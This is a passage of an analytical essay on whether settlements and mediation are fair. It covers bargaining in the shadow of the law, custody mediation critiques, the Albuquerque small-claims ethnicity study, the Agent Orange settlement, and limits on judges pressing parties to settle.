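The settlement range is now $18,000 wider, though the collision, the evidence and the law are the same. That makes a deal easier to reach, but if the two sides settle at the midpoint, she gets $9,000 less. An insurer that knows about the rent could offer $25,000. She would have refused that before, but now it leaves her better off than going to trial.

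Every settlement between $22,000 and $80,000 is voluntary in the sense that both sides prefer it to a trial, but the model doesn't show that any of them is fair. Shavell (2026), in *Settlement of Litigation May Increase or Decrease Deterrence and Social Welfare*, assumes that the parties will settle somewhere in the range. A mediator who cares only about agreement has no reason to prefer $60,000 to $25,000, since either ends the case.

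Preferring a deal to a trial is also weak evidence of consent, because it doesn't show how the parties reached the deal. Erlanger, Chambliss and Melli (1987), in *Participation and Flexibility in Informal Processes*, quote the researcher Vidmar, who argued against calling mediation consensual if it gets compliance by coercion.

The expected judgment is a useful benchmark of fairness because it stays at $60,000 when the worker falls behind with her rent. By that measure, an offer of $25,000 is low, even though she has good reason to take it. But no court would award $60,000, because she would win either $100,000 or nothing. The figure is also too low if the van driver ran the light, and too high if the worker did.

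The figure also includes any unfairness in the courts. If local juries undervalue injuries to people of her race, as the lawyers Menkel-Meadow met in Los Angeles seemed to assume some would, her expected judgment is already lower. The estimated chance of winning can also change during the case. Rhee, who rejects the assumption that settling is better than litigating, points out that spending money on a case reduces the uncertainty about it. An estimate made before discovery may prove badly wrong afterwards. In a custody dispute, a 50 per cent chance of having a child full-time is very different from having the child for half of every week.

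A settlement far below the expected judgment needs an explanation, but it may have a good one. A worker, for example, might accept less because she wants privacy or cannot face being questioned in court.

### The defence of settlement and its conditions

Any settlement in the wrist case saves the two sides $40,000 and spares them the risk of losing everything. Divorcing parents who settle also avoid accusing each other in court and can get on with their lives sooner. Mnookin and Kornhauser added that studies had found that children did better when their parents agreed on custody. But parents who can agree may be easier to live with anyway, so the studies are weaker evidence that settlement helps children than they seem.

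Mnookin and Kornhauser's best argument was for letting parents, rather than judges, decide what happens to their child. To decide what is best for a child, a judge has to make predictions that psychology cannot support and choose between values on which people disagree. The parents know the child better and will have to carry out the arrangement. They may make a mistake, but so may the judge, and often no one could show which was wrong. Mnookin and Kornhauser therefore wanted courts to overrule parents only to prevent neglect or abuse, as with any other family.

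Parents can also agree to terms that a court would not impose. In 1979 no American state required joint custody when parents disagreed about it, but some courts would approve it if both parents wanted it. Parents can also design terms to cope with distrust. A father who owes $25,000 in support until his child grows up may prefer to pay it monthly, because he can then stop paying if the mother blocks his visits. She can make visits harder if he stops paying. Most courts would accept neither excuse, but the threat of retaliation may lead both parents to keep their promises at less expense than a lawsuit.

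Mnookin and Kornhauser used this point against a proposal by Goldstein, Freud and Solnit to give the parent with custody complete control over visits. Under that rule, a father who wanted only weekend visits could not rely on the mother's promise to allow them, because no court would enforce it. He might then fight for full custody to avoid losing contact with his child, so a rule meant to prevent later disputes could cause more disputes during the divorce.

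Settlement can even make a claim worth bringing. In an example from Shavell, an injured person must spend $45,000 preparing a case and another $60,000 on the trial, and is certain to win $100,000. If trial were the only option, she would lose $5,000 by suing, so she would not sue. If she can settle for $90,000 after preparing the case, she comes out $45,000 ahead, and potential injurers have a reason to be careful. But a trial would have cost the injurer $165,000, so when victims would sue anyway, settlement lowers what injurers pay and may make them less careful.

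This defence is strong, but it requires the parties to know the law, or at least to be able to predict roughly what a court would do, and many litigants cannot. Otherwise the more frightened person accepts worse terms to avoid the uncertainty, as in the custody example. Mnookin and Kornhauser recognised this and recommended leaving money to private agreement only "against a backdrop of fair standards".

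A trial must also be affordable. If the worker's claim were worth only $30,000, a 60 per cent chance of winning would be worth $18,000, less than the $20,000 cost of the trial. An insurer that knew this could refuse to offer her anything, because she would expect to lose money by suing. Shavell's model gives the same result. Telling her that settlement saves the cost of a trial makes little sense when she could never have afforded one.

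Finally, she needs competent advice. Suppose she can wait for her money, but someone convinces her that her chance of winning is 40 per cent when it is really 60. She will think her floor is $20,000 and may accept $30,000, although a trial is worth $40,000 to her. She would then have consented to a deal that made her worse off, and might never find out that it did.

A judge who reviews the agreement could catch such a mistake, but probably not in a four-minute hearing. Mnookin and Kornhauser doubted that most couples needed this protection, because spouses usually have similar educations and understand their own finances. That assumption needs testing, particularly given the research on gender in mediation. They suggested that if review was necessary, the law should define a normal range of terms, and judges should closely examine only the agreements outside it. This seems a better use of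 judges' time than a brief look at every case, but it would not answer Fiss's objection about lost precedents.

### Do settlements follow the law?

A direct test would compare the terms of many settlements before and after a change in the law. *Effects of the Joint Custody Law in Italy*, which examines court-approved separation agreements, notes that few researchers have done this because the records are hard to obtain. Most of the evidence is less direct.

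Halla and Hölzl (2007), in *Bargaining at Divorce*, studied a reform that introduced joint custody where previously only one parent could have custody. Their model predicted that the reform would allow some parents to agree who could not under the old law, and the data showed that more parents did divorce by mutual consent. This fits Mnookin and Kornhauser's view that compromise is hard when the thing in dispute cannot be divided. The study shows that the law affects whether people settle, but not whether they settle on the terms a court would have ordered.

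Stevenson and Wolfers, in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*, compared American states that made divorce easier at different times. They found that suicides among women fell sharply after the reforms. One possible reason is that a wife who can leave more easily has a stronger bargaining position even if she stays. But some women may have benefited simply by leaving, so the result is only weak evidence about bargaining.

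The most direct challenge came from Jacob (1992), who interviewed 96 recently divorced parents in and around Chicago for *The Elusive Shadow of the Law* about how they had settled custody and child support. Only a third said that their understanding of the law had played a part. The share was the same among people who had first thought about the divorce in terms of legal rights and those who had thought mainly about family relationships. Most used their lawyers for information or paperwork, and only 36 said that a lawyer had negotiated for them. Jacob concluded that the law casts a dim shadow over divorce and that Mnookin and Kornhauser had perhaps chosen a poor example. He also cited Melli, Erlanger and Chambliss, who had suggested that divorce courts work in the shadow of bargaining, since judges mostly adopt what the couple has already decided.

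Jacob's sample was small and no longer random, because he interviewed only 14 per cent of the people he had selected. His question may also have missed some of the law's influence. A mother might never discuss custody because everyone assumes she will get it, and they may assume so partly because courts have usually decided that way. Jacob accepted that people may fail to recall such subtle effects.

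Child support was a clear exception to Jacob's main finding. Illinois guidelines set a minimum payment as a percentage of the absent parent's net income, and for 72 per cent of his respondents this made the amount non-negotiable. Only 39 per cent felt they had much or some influence over it, compared with 80 per cent for custody. Jacob thought the guidelines had taken power away from parents. The guidelines may also have protected some parents, since a father cannot easily demand lower payments in return for dropping a custody claim if both parents believe the amount is fixed.

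But many of them had misunderstood the law. Most respondents remembered a fixed percentage, when the guidelines set a minimum. One mother said the figure for two children was 25 per cent of net pay, while a father said his lawyer had told him 27. A parent with good grounds for more than the minimum might never have asked for it.

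## Unequal parties in custody mediation and small claims

Mnookin and Kornhauser were willing to let most couples settle privately because they assumed spouses could usually look after their own interests. Trina Grillo, a law professor at the University of San Francisco, thought this was often untrue of mothers in compulsory mediation. She was a mediator herself, and Menkel-Meadow recalls in *What Trina Taught Me* that the two trained together. Grillo's article *The Mediation Alternative* (1991) attacked California's system for custody disputes.

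### Grillo's critique of compulsory mediation

Since 1981 California has required parents who disagree about custody or visits to try mediation before a judge will hear the dispute. They did not have to reach an agreement, but in some counties the mediator could then recommend to the judge where the children should live. This gave the mediator some power over the result, since a mother who rejected terms the mediator favoured might find the mediator advising the judge against her.

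Grillo also objected that mediators often treated anger as an obstacle to agreement and encouraged parents to stay calm. She thought this was harder on women, whom people judge more harshly for showing anger. Pauli's *Trina Grillo* describes the mother's position as an impossible dilemma, because she was losing her voice whether she was calm and cooperative or bitter and enraged.

Many mediators also discouraged talk of past faults. Suppose a father who missed most of his visits last year now asks to have the children for half of every week. When the mother brings up the missed visits, the mediator asks both parents to concentrate on the future, even though the father's record is her best evidence of what he will do. California had abolished fault as a ground for divorce, but a judge deciding what was best for the children could still consider how each parent had looked after them.

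Mediators had this rule because parents who spend the session accusing each other may leave without a plan, and they will have to cooperate for years. But the rule favours whichever parent has the worse record.

The California statute also let mediators keep the parents' lawyers out of the room. A mother without advice might not know that a judge would care about the missed visits, so she might underestimate her chances in court and accept too little.

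Grillo did not object to mediation that both parents had freely chosen. She drew her evidence from women's stories and social science research. This evidence can show how mediation goes wrong, but not how often it does or whether mothers would have done better in court.

### Informality and prejudice

Richard Delgado and colleagues had argued more broadly in *Fairness and Formality* (1985) that a prejudiced person may act on the prejudice in one setting and restrain it in another. A courtroom has fixed rules, a public record and a judge whose job is to be impartial, all of which remind people to behave fairly. Mediation has fewer of these restraints, so Delgado and colleagues expected members of ethnic minorities to do worse there than in court.

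An experiment by Thibaut, Walker and Lind (1972) gives the theory some support. They presented law students with a test case and a list of lawful and unlawful factors, and told them to consider only the lawful ones. Even students who admitted to a bias gave the unlawful factors less weight. This suggests that rules can restrain someone who has to decide a case. But a mediator does not decide the case, and the prejudiced person may be the other party. If a defendant thinks less of a claimant because she is Hispanic, a judge can order him to pay anyway, but in mediation she gets only what he agrees to.

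### The small claims study in Albuquerque

The main test of Delgado's hypothesis was the MetroCourt study, in a small claims court in Albuquerque, New Mexico. *MetroCourt Project Final Report* (Hermann, LaFree and colleagues, 1993) presented the first results. *The Effects of Participants' Ethnicity and Gender on Monetary Outcomes* (LaFree and Rack, 1996) analysed the monetary outcomes in more detail. The court heard claims of up to $5,000, such as unpaid debts, landlord-tenant disputes and complaints about poor work. The researchers collected 323 cases that judges decided and 280 that went to mediation.

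Mediation was free and voluntary, and half the sessions lasted more than 70 minutes. The mediators were volunteers with at least 40 hours of training, and they worked in pairs. The mediation centre told them not to give opinions on settlements or on what a court might decide.

The researchers chose at random which cases to invite to mediation, but they did not run a randomised trial. Parties could refuse, and claimants with lawyers refused more often. The court cases in the study were ones that judges had just decided, and about a quarter had already been through a failed mediation.

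LaFree and Rack divided the amount each claimant obtained by the amount claimed. The measure excluded mediations that ended in impasse and cases that ended mainly in something other than money, such as the return of property. That left 153 mediated cases and 306 adjudicated ones. Most of the minority parties were Hispanic. LaFree and Rack used "Anglo" for non-Hispanic whites.

| | Claimants received, in court | Claimants received, in mediation | Defendants paid, in court | Defendants paid, in mediation |
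|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anglo men | 73.5% | 71.2% | 56.9% | 62.0% |
| Anglo women | 60.1% | 68.9% | 68.1% | 48.5% |
| Minority men | 55.3% | 39.8% | 68.7% | 66.4% |
| Minority women | 65.3% | 45.8% | 75.4% | 65.2% |

For every $1,000 claimed, Anglo men who settled in mediation received $712 on average and minority men received $398. As a share of the claim, the gap between them was 31 percentage points in mediation and 18 in court. Mediation did not have the same effect among defendants. Minority women paid a smaller share of the claim in mediation than in court, and Anglo women paid the least of all.

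Much of the disparity came from the kinds of cases people brought. Companies collecting debts recovered a larger share than other claimants, and claimants with lawyers also recovered a larger share in court. Minority claimants were more often individuals suing on their own behalf. After accounting for these differences, LaFree and Rack found no significant effect of ethnicity or gender in court. In mediation, minority men still received about 20 percentage points less than Anglo men with similar cases. The gap for minority women was 15 points, which could have been due to chance.

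This is weaker support for Delgado than it may appear. The remaining gap for minority men was 8 points in court and about 12 points wider in mediation, but with so few cases, the margin of error on that difference is around 20 points either way. LaFree and Rack also had no direct measure of each claim's strength, and someone who asks for twice what they are owed will seem to do badly in either setting. They described the support for the hypothesis as limited.

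The results also varied with the mediators' ethnicity. With two Anglo mediators, Anglo claimants received 71.5 per cent of what they claimed and minority claimants 37.4 per cent. With one Anglo and one minority mediator, the figures were 75.9 and 40.6 per cent. With two minority mediators, they were 60.7 and 49.5 per cent. This last gap was still 11 percentage points, and about half of the narrowing came from Anglo claimants receiving less. Hermann and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the disparity disappeared in this group, which contained only 16 minority claimants.

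Having a mediator of the same sex did not protect minority women. In six cases where two women mediated a minority woman's claim, she received 6 per cent of it on average, compared with 67 per cent for claimants in the other cases with two female mediators. Six cases are too few to support a general conclusion about female mediators. Including those that ended without money, there were ten such mediations. All ten produced an agreement, nine of them during the session, so a programme that judged these mediators by their settlement rate would have given them a perfect score.

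LaFree and Rack found signs that both defendants and mediators contributed to the gap. Defendants conceded less to minority claimants, and Anglo mediators seemed more willing to treat a minority claimant's demand for money as negotiable. In one vandalism case, a Hispanic man had witnesses, and his Anglo neighbours had admitted most of the damage. The two Anglo mediators described him as "rigid and authoritarian" and turned to helping the neighbours work out what they wanted.

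Minority claimants may also have cared less about money. They settled for something other than money in 26.1 per cent of cases, compared with 12.5 per cent for Anglo claimants, and were more satisfied when they did. An agreement that pays a claimant nothing is not unfair if she would rather have her fence repaired than receive a cheque. But minority claimants also dropped their claims nearly three times as often as Anglo claimants, and at least two of those who did got nothing in exchange.

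### Satisfied with less money

The MetroCourt researchers telephoned the parties afterwards, usually within eight weeks, to ask how satisfied they were. Minority claimants received less money than Anglo claimants, especially in mediation, yet they were more likely to be satisfied with the mediation process. Minority women were the most satisfied group, even though they tended to receive less as claimants and pay more as defendants. White women were the least satisfied, although they paid less in mediation than in court.

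One claimant, a Hispanic woman who owned a jewellery business, sued an Anglo businessman for damaging a silver belt buckle. She accepted a settlement that gave her no money. She told the researchers that she was not happy with it but had not felt comfortable confronting him, yet she also said she was "very satisfied" with the outcome. She may have meant that she was relieved to avoid a fight, which is a real benefit but does not show that the terms were good.

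A claimant may also be satisfied because she does not know what she gave up. The Albuquerque mediators were not supposed to predict what a judge would do, so someone without a lawyer had little to compare an offer with. People also judge a process by how others treat them. In *Process Matters*, Howe and Fiala (2008) surveyed parties in New Mexico small claims mediations and found that satisfaction depended on parts of the process connected with the mediator's behaviour and skills. Shack (2018), in *The Role of Prejudice and Bias in ADR*, describes research finding that people of lower status rely more on how they are treated when deciding whether an outcome was fair.

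This makes satisfaction surveys a poor way to detect unfair settlements. A kind and attentive mediator can leave a claimant pleased with $200 when a judge would have awarded her $800. Hermann and colleagues also found that people who reached an agreement were far more likely to be satisfied with mediation than those who did not. So a mediator who presses for agreement could raise both the settlement rate and the satisfaction score without improving anyone's terms.

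What the parties said still matters, because they knew better than the researchers how much they valued privacy, an apology or an evening without an argument. A lower settlement can also be worth more than a judgment if the defendant is more likely to pay it. *Mediation and Adjudication in the Small Claims Court* reviews earlier research that found better compliance with mediated outcomes than with judgments. If 90 per cent of defendants paid a $700 settlement and 60 per cent paid a $1,000 judgment, claimants would collect an average of $630 from the settlement and $600 from the judgment. One Anglo lawyer who collected debts in Albuquerque let people tell her what they could afford because, she said, "I find you get more that way."

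Other research has not settled whether mediation disadvantages minorities. Shack describes a 2017 review in which Bachar and Hensler found that 38 studies of mediation and arbitration had contradictory results and methods too weak for firm conclusions. They still thought the evidence pointed towards women and minority men doing worse in mediation than white men. *Role of Ethnic and Gender Differences in Mediated Conflicts* (1995) covered 27,852 community mediation cases in New York State. Ethnicity and gender were related to the outcome, but also to the type of dispute and the degree of violence, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of prejudice.

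### Randomised studies of custody mediation

The best evidence for custody mediation comes from Robert Emery, a psychologist at the University of Virginia. In the 1980s he and his colleagues took families who had asked a court to decide custody and randomly assigned them to either an offer of mediation or the usual court process. Random assignment should have made the two groups similar at the start, which the Albuquerque researchers could not assume. Four of the 35 families in the mediation group went on to a court hearing, compared with 26 of the 36 in the other group.

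Emery's team followed the families for twelve years. By then, among parents who lived apart from their children, about 30 per cent of those who had mediated saw them at least weekly, compared with 9 per cent of those who had litigated. The extra contact did not lead to more conflict between the parents. This is an impressive result for mediation that lasted only about five hours on average, though 71 families is a small sample.

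Fathers who mediated were much more satisfied than those who litigated, while mothers reported few differences. Virginia judges at that time usually gave mothers custody, so a mother had less to gain from avoiding court. Grillo might have replied that fathers gained because mediation weakened mothers' legal position. But children whose parents mediated also kept in closer touch with both parents, which a mother may want too. Since the families could refuse mediation, we can learn little from the study about compulsory mediation.

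Violence between the parents makes free agreement much harder. StopVAW, a website on violence against women, points out that a woman whose partner has beaten her may constantly weigh the risk of defying him, even if she doesn't look frightened. Krieger (2002), in *The Dangers of Mediation in Domestic Violence Cases*, argued that compulsory mediation exposes such women to further harm and makes violence a private matter again, after the battered women's movement had fought to make it a public one.

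Slate's *Breaking Up Is Hard Enough to Do* (2010) made the opposite case. It quoted a mediation service that refused any case involving domestic violence, and a victim who, ten years later, still considered her cross-examination the worst experience of her life. A ban on mediation sends women like her to court even if they don't want to go.

Amy Holtzworth-Munroe, Connie Beck and colleagues (2021) ran a randomised trial in Washington, DC, of 196 cases in which parents had reported worrying levels of partner violence. Some went to court as usual. Others had mediation by video, or shuttle mediation, in which the parents stay in separate rooms throughout. Parents felt safer in mediation than in litigation, and the litigated cases took about twice as long to finish.

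The court screened parents for violence, used trained staff and kept the parents apart. The researchers recommended mediation only with strong safety measures and only when each parent was independently willing. Their results therefore count against a complete ban, but they do not support compulsory joint sessions like those Grillo described. Parents who feel safe may still agree to unfair terms.

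### Lawyers, screening and the mediator's duty

Letting lawyers attend would answer one of Grillo's complaints. In Maine, lawyers normally went with their clients to compulsory divorce mediation. *Bring in the Lawyers* (McEwen, Rogers and Maiman, 1995) argued that this protected clients better than detailed rules for mediators would. A lawyer can tell a mother that the judge will want to hear about missed visits, and can raise them for her if she is afraid to.

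The Albuquerque figures are less encouraging. In court, claimants with lawyers received 28 percentage points more of their claims than others with similar cases. In mediation the difference was 4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. But few of the mediated claimants had lawyers, and some of those lawyers were debt collectors who accepted less in the hope of being paid. The figures are weak evidence of how a lawyer would help a frightened parent. The larger difficulty is that many people mediate because they cannot afford a lawyer.

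Screening costs less, but a mediator who only watches how a couple behave may miss the danger, because an abused woman may appear calm. Staff need to question each parent alone before any joint session. Opting out should also be easy. A mother who has to accuse her husband of violence in a document he will read may prefer to attend the mediation. A court could instead let either parent decline without giving a reason, which would also deal with Grillo's objection to compulsion. Some parents who would have benefited from mediation would then refuse it, but Emery's results suggest that many would accept mediation if it were offered.

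Welsh (2017), in *Do You Believe in Magic?*, proposes changes to mediation itself. She draws on research showing that people of low status may neither expect nor want to speak up. She wants mediators to meet each party privately beforehand to build trust, and courts to collect feedback on how mediators perform. She also proposes online tools that would give people information before the session and time to think about what they want. These tools seem especially useful for someone without a lawyer, provided the information includes what a judge could order.

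Welsh also recommends a more diverse group of mediators and training in implicit bias, or prejudice people do not notice in themselves. The Albuquerque results give some support for diversity, but they do not show that matching mediators to the parties would make settlements fairer. Minority women did worst with two female mediators, and the ethnic gap was about as wide with one Anglo and one minority mediator as with two Anglo mediators.

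Welsh's most demanding suggestion, made tentatively, is to require mediators in some kinds of cases to act against extreme unfairness or coercion. Many mediators would see this as taking sides. It would also require them to judge what a claim was worth, which the Albuquerque mediators were not supposed to do. Mediators could easily misjudge a claim, especially after hearing each side for half an hour without sworn evidence.

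A narrower duty would avoid most of this difficulty. If a claimant is about to give up a $1,000 claim for $60, the mediator could speak to her alone, ask why she wants to accept, and make sure she knows that she can still ask a judge to decide. She could sign if she would rather have the $60 and go home. If she was accepting only because she thought she had no choice, she could turn down the offer, and the mediator would have to record an impasse.

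## Judges who press for settlement, and the Agent Orange case

American judges discuss settlement terms with the lawyers, and sometimes with their clients, in private meetings before trial called settlement conferences. In the wrist case, the judge might call both lawyers into chambers a week before trial, ask for their latest figures, and tell the insurer's lawyer that $33,000 is too little. Some courts assign the conference to another judge, but often the judge who holds it will also preside at the trial. That judge may tell a claimant that her case is weak and later decide what evidence the jury hears, whereas a mediator who tells her the same thing has no power over what happens to the case next.

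### Resnik's critique of managerial judging

In *Managerial Judges* (1982), the law professor Judith Resnik argued that federal judges had traditionally waited for the parties to bring them questions to decide, but that many now took charge of a lawsuit soon after it began, set its timetable and urged the parties to settle. Wolff's *Managerial judging and substantive law* credits Resnik with coining the term "managerial judging" for this practice.

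Resnik objected mainly that so little controls this power. A judge who decides a case works from evidence that both sides have seen, gives reasons and can expect an appeal. A judge who manages a case often talks to the lawyers informally, without a record, and may learn things that would be inadmissible at trial. If the parties settle, neither is likely to appeal. If they don't, the judge tries the case knowing which side rejected the advice, and may resent that side. Resnik also thought judges had adopted these methods with little evidence that they saved time or money. In a later essay, quoted by the law professor Parness, she contrasted judges' rulings, which need a factual record and reasons and can be appealed, with a system that justifies results by the parties' consent.

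Supporters of settlement conferences reply that negotiations often stall because neither side wants to look weak by making the first serious offer, and that a judge can get them moving. The foreword to a report on settlement published by the Federal Judicial Center, the research body of the federal courts, told judges to encourage early agreement without coercing it, and to spend no more court time on this than the likely savings justified.

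Welsh (2001), in *The Thinning Vision of Self-Determination in Court-Connected Mediation*, cites research in which lawyers preferred judges who pointed out law or evidence the lawyers had overlooked. She also cites a survey in which about 10 per cent of federal and state judges said they intervened aggressively, using direct pressure. Another study identified about 70 techniques that judges used to get cases settled. Its participants considered 17 of them unethical, including moving a case to another district on the day of trial so that the parties would settle to avoid the journey.

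### The Agent Orange settlement

American forces in Vietnam sprayed a herbicide called Agent Orange to destroy the jungle that hid enemy troops. It contained traces of dioxin, which causes cancer in animals. Veterans later blamed the herbicide for their cancers and liver damage, their wives' miscarriages and birth defects in their children. They brought a class action against seven companies that had made Agent Orange, including Dow Chemical and Monsanto. Jack Weinstein, a federal judge in Brooklyn, took over the case in 1983 and set the trial for Monday 7 May 1984.

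Peter Schuck, a law professor at Yale, reconstructed what followed in his book *Agent Orange on Trial*. *The Role of Judges in Settling Complex Cases* (Schuck, 1986) uses the case as its example of what a judge can do to bring about a settlement. Weinstein appointed three lawyers as special masters, officials who carry out particular tasks for a court, and asked them to negotiate an agreement. One was Kenneth Feinberg, who later ran the compensation fund for the families of people killed on September 11.

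Time's *Winning Peace with Honor* described the final weekend. Two of the masters worked round the clock, carrying proposals between courtrooms while the lawyers napped on tables and benches. The veterans' side wanted $250 million plus interest, and the companies offered $100 million without it. At midnight on Sunday they were still $70 million apart. Weinstein refused to postpone the trial. Less than three hours later he told the veterans' lawyers that the case was over if they took $180 million, and they accepted.

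According to Multinational Monitor's *The Agent Orange Trials* (1991), Weinstein had also told them that their evidence was weak and that a trial lasting years might bankrupt them, and had hinted that they might be personally liable if they refused to settle. The magazine was very critical of the deal. Victor Yannacone, who had led the veterans' case in its early years, calls the settlement coerced in *The Agent Orange Litigation Timetable*. These are hostile accounts of private conversations, but Time's friendlier version also includes the approaching trial and the judge's choice of figure.

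The companies were under pressure too. Their best defence was that they had made the herbicide to the government's specifications. Weinstein had left that defence to be decided at trial, where a Brooklyn jury would see men who had fallen ill after serving their country. He kept important legal questions open, which gave both sides a reason to fear the result.

Some of the veterans' lawyers had another reason to settle. They had agreed among themselves that those who lent money for the case would get it back three times over before the rest divided the fees. The return was the same whether the case ended in a week or after years of appeals, so a quick settlement suited the lenders. A federal appeals court struck down this arrangement in 1987 because it set the lawyers' interests against their clients'.

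According to Multinational Monitor, Schuck pointed out that Weinstein never explained how he arrived at $180 million. The figure was close to $175 million, the midpoint between $250 million and $100 million. Negotiators often settle by splitting the difference, but the result depends on what each side chose to demand and need not reflect the strength of the claims.

Because this was a class action, the settlement needed Judge Weinstein's approval. He withheld it until he had held public hearings on whether the deal was fair, as The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* reported at the time. Hundreds of people spoke at hearings in five cities, many of them against the deal, and he then approved it. He was reviewing a figure he had proposed himself. The appeals court upheld the settlement in 1987, though it described the sum as only "nuisance value", meaning what a defendant will pay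 to get rid of a doubtful claim.

The money went mainly to totally disabled veterans and to the families of those who had died. They did not have to prove that Agent Orange was the cause. According to the Department of Veterans Affairs, about 105,000 people applied and some 52,000 received cash payments, which averaged about $3,800. The most a veteran could get was $12,800. Part of the fund paid for social services for veterans' families in all fifty states.

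### Whether the veterans did better by settling

Weinstein (2009), in *Comments on Owen M. Fiss, Against Settlement (1984)*, defended the Agent Orange settlement. He accepted that some cases must go to judgment, such as *Brown v. Board of Education*, on which he had worked as a lawyer. The segregated states had offered to improve black schools while keeping them separate, and the plaintiffs were right to refuse. But he called settlement "essential" in the Agent Orange case because the veterans were sick, the government was ignoring them, and they would probably have lost at trial.

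The science at that time supports him. Reason's *Of Agent Orange and Toxic Torts*, a review of Schuck's book, notes that studies of veterans had found no significant link between exposure and any disease except chloracne, a severe skin condition. Even if dioxin had caused some cancers, each veteran would have had to show that it caused his own, how much of the herbicide he had encountered, and which company made it.

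The cases of a few hundred veterans who left the class to pursue their own claims offer a rough test of what a trial would have brought. Weinstein dismissed them without a trial in 1985, mainly because the veterans could not prove causation. These veterans got nothing, while disabled veterans who had stayed in the class could collect from the fund. One weakness of the comparison is that the same judge decided both. But the appeals court upheld the dismissals for a different reason, accepting the companies' defence that they had supplied what the government ordered. If that defence would also have defeated the class, the expected judgment was close to zero and $180 million was a good result. Paying could still have made sense for the companies, since even a 2 per cent chance of a $9 billion verdict amounts to an expected loss of $180 million.

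Veterans who fell ill later have a stronger complaint. The Texas Observer (1991) described a group who had not known they were sick when the case settled. The companies argued that the settlement covered them anyway, and the veterans asked how someone else's lawyers could settle a claim before they knew they had one. The fund later ran out before it had compensated everyone, according to the ABA Journal's *Today in Legal History*, and in 2003 the Supreme Court allowed new lawsuits to go ahead. These lawsuits failed in 2008, again because the companies had followed government specifications. A judgment in 1984 would therefore probably not have helped these veterans either, but no one would have traded away their claims without asking them.

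By the early 1990s, an Institute of Medicine committee had found sufficient evidence linking the herbicides to several cancers, including non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. Congress had also made it easier for veterans to claim disability benefits, which for many were worth far more than their share of the fund. Weinstein suggested that the settlement had eased veterans' distress while they organised to get this help. It may have, but a public trial might have helped their campaign as much or more.

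Weinstein's defence is convincing as far as the money goes, but it is less clear whether it justifies how he got the agreement. He could have ruled openly in 1984 that the veterans had too little evidence, giving reasons they could challenge on appeal. But the companies would then have had little reason to pay anything. The veterans got $180 million partly because Weinstein expressed his doubts in private and left the companies uncertain how he would rule. Resnik criticised this kind of power, but the veterans, whom it pressed hardest, probably gained from it in this case.

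A judge can also use this power to raise an offer. In 2010 Judge Alvin Hellerstein rejected a settlement for about 10,000 people who had worked in the dust at Ground Zero, partly because he thought it too small. The lawyers came back with a better one, worth up to $716 million, which would take effect only if 95 per cent of the claimants accepted it. Hellerstein then held what he called a fairness hearing. GlobeSt's *Ground Zero Settlement Okayed* (2010) reported that the hearing lasted nearly seven hours and was clearly an effort to persuade the claimants.

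### How hard a judge may push

American appeal courts do limit how hard judges can press for settlement. In the Second Circuit's *Kothe v. Smith* (1985), a patient sued a doctor for $2 million. Three weeks before trial, the judge apparently recommended settling for between $20,000 and $30,000. He warned that if the parties settled for a similar sum after the trial began, he would penalise whoever had caused the delay. The patient's lawyer told the judge that the patient would accept $20,000 but asked him not to tell the other side. The doctor never received a demand below $50,000, and he offered $5,000 the day before trial.

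The case settled for $20,000 after one day of trial, and the judge ordered the doctor to pay $2,480 towards the patient's expenses and the court's. The judge said he wanted to get the attention of insurance carriers. The appeals court cancelled the penalty. It held that a judge may encourage settlement but may not use penalties to force it, and that a defendant need not bid against himself. The doctor could not have known that $20,000 would be enough, because only the judge and the patient's side knew it. His lawyer was also entitled to value the case differently after hearing the patient testify.

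Judges may still control their timetables. The Third Circuit (1990) considered a $1,000 fine for any asbestos case that settled after a fixed date. Welsh reports that it accepted such fines, but only if the judge first gave the parties notice and a hearing. Judges can also require people to attend a settlement conference and listen, but not to make an offer. In *Heileman Brewing Co Inc v. Joseph Oat Corporation*, a company sent its lawyers to a settlement conference but no one from the company itself. The judge charged it $5,860.01 for the other parties' costs, and the appeals court upheld the order in 1989. But when another judge penalised two government lawyers for making no offer, an appeals court reversed him.

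Verbal pressure is harder to challenge. McConnell (2019) describes a judge who met a plaintiff privately and told him that cases like his never worked out unless they settled. The appeals court expressed concern. In another case McConnell discusses, the court recognised a trial judge's "settlement fever" but did not think it serious enough to remove him.

The Hawaii case of *Associates Financial Services v. Mijo*, which Welsh analyses at length, shows how much a judge can say without it counting as coercion in law. Roy and Kimie Mijo had mortgaged their home to raise money for their son Warren's business. The lender sued to take the house, claiming about $134,000, and the Mijos made eight counterclaims. At a first settlement conference in 1991, before a different judge, the lender offered them a new mortgage for $100,000. They wanted the debt cancelled and $150,000 in compensation.

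Three days before the week of the trial, the lawyers met the trial judge, Wendell Huddy, for nearly four hours while the family waited in the hallway. Towards noon, the Mijos' lawyer told Warren that the lender would now accept a new loan of $82,500 and that this was probably the best the family could get. Warren went into the judge's chambers, where Huddy discussed what a jury might award and recommended that the family settle. Warren later testified that he had felt "pretty much pressured" because Huddy would be in charge of the trial the following week.

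Three or four minutes after the parents first heard of the offer, they were in the courtroom. Huddy asked whether they understood each term, and they mostly said yes or nodded. But when he asked Kimie whether she understood the settlement, she said "Not quite" and asked why they had to pay more. Roy wanted the lowest possible monthly payment so they would not get into trouble again. Huddy restated the terms and moved on. He asked each of them whether anyone was forcing them, and each said no.

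The Mijos then refused to sign the documents. The lender asked the court to enforce the agreement, and Huddy himself granted the request. An intermediate appeals court found that he had made an implied threat amounting to duress. In 1998 the Supreme Court of Hawaii disagreed. It held that a judge may give an opinion of a case and recommend a settlement, even on the eve of trial, and it found no open threat. It also noted that the Mijos had never asked for more time.

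The terms may have been reasonable, since the new loan was more than $50,000 below the lender's claim and the Mijos risked losing the house at trial. But the Supreme Court was deciding whether they had agreed freely, and their answers in the courtroom are poor evidence of that. Someone who has just heard the trial judge recommend a deal is unlikely to tell him in public that he is forcing her into it. Their answers would have been better evidence if they had had even one night to talk it over with their lawyer.

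Welsh found that the decision was typical. Courts have set aside settlements after explicit threats, but rarely because a judge criticised one side's case or urged particular terms. Courts have not always agreed about threats. A New Jersey court set aside a settlement because the judge had coerced a man with clinical depression, but a Massachusetts court upheld one although a woman with depression and newly diagnosed Parkinson's disease said the judge had threatened to start the trial immediately.

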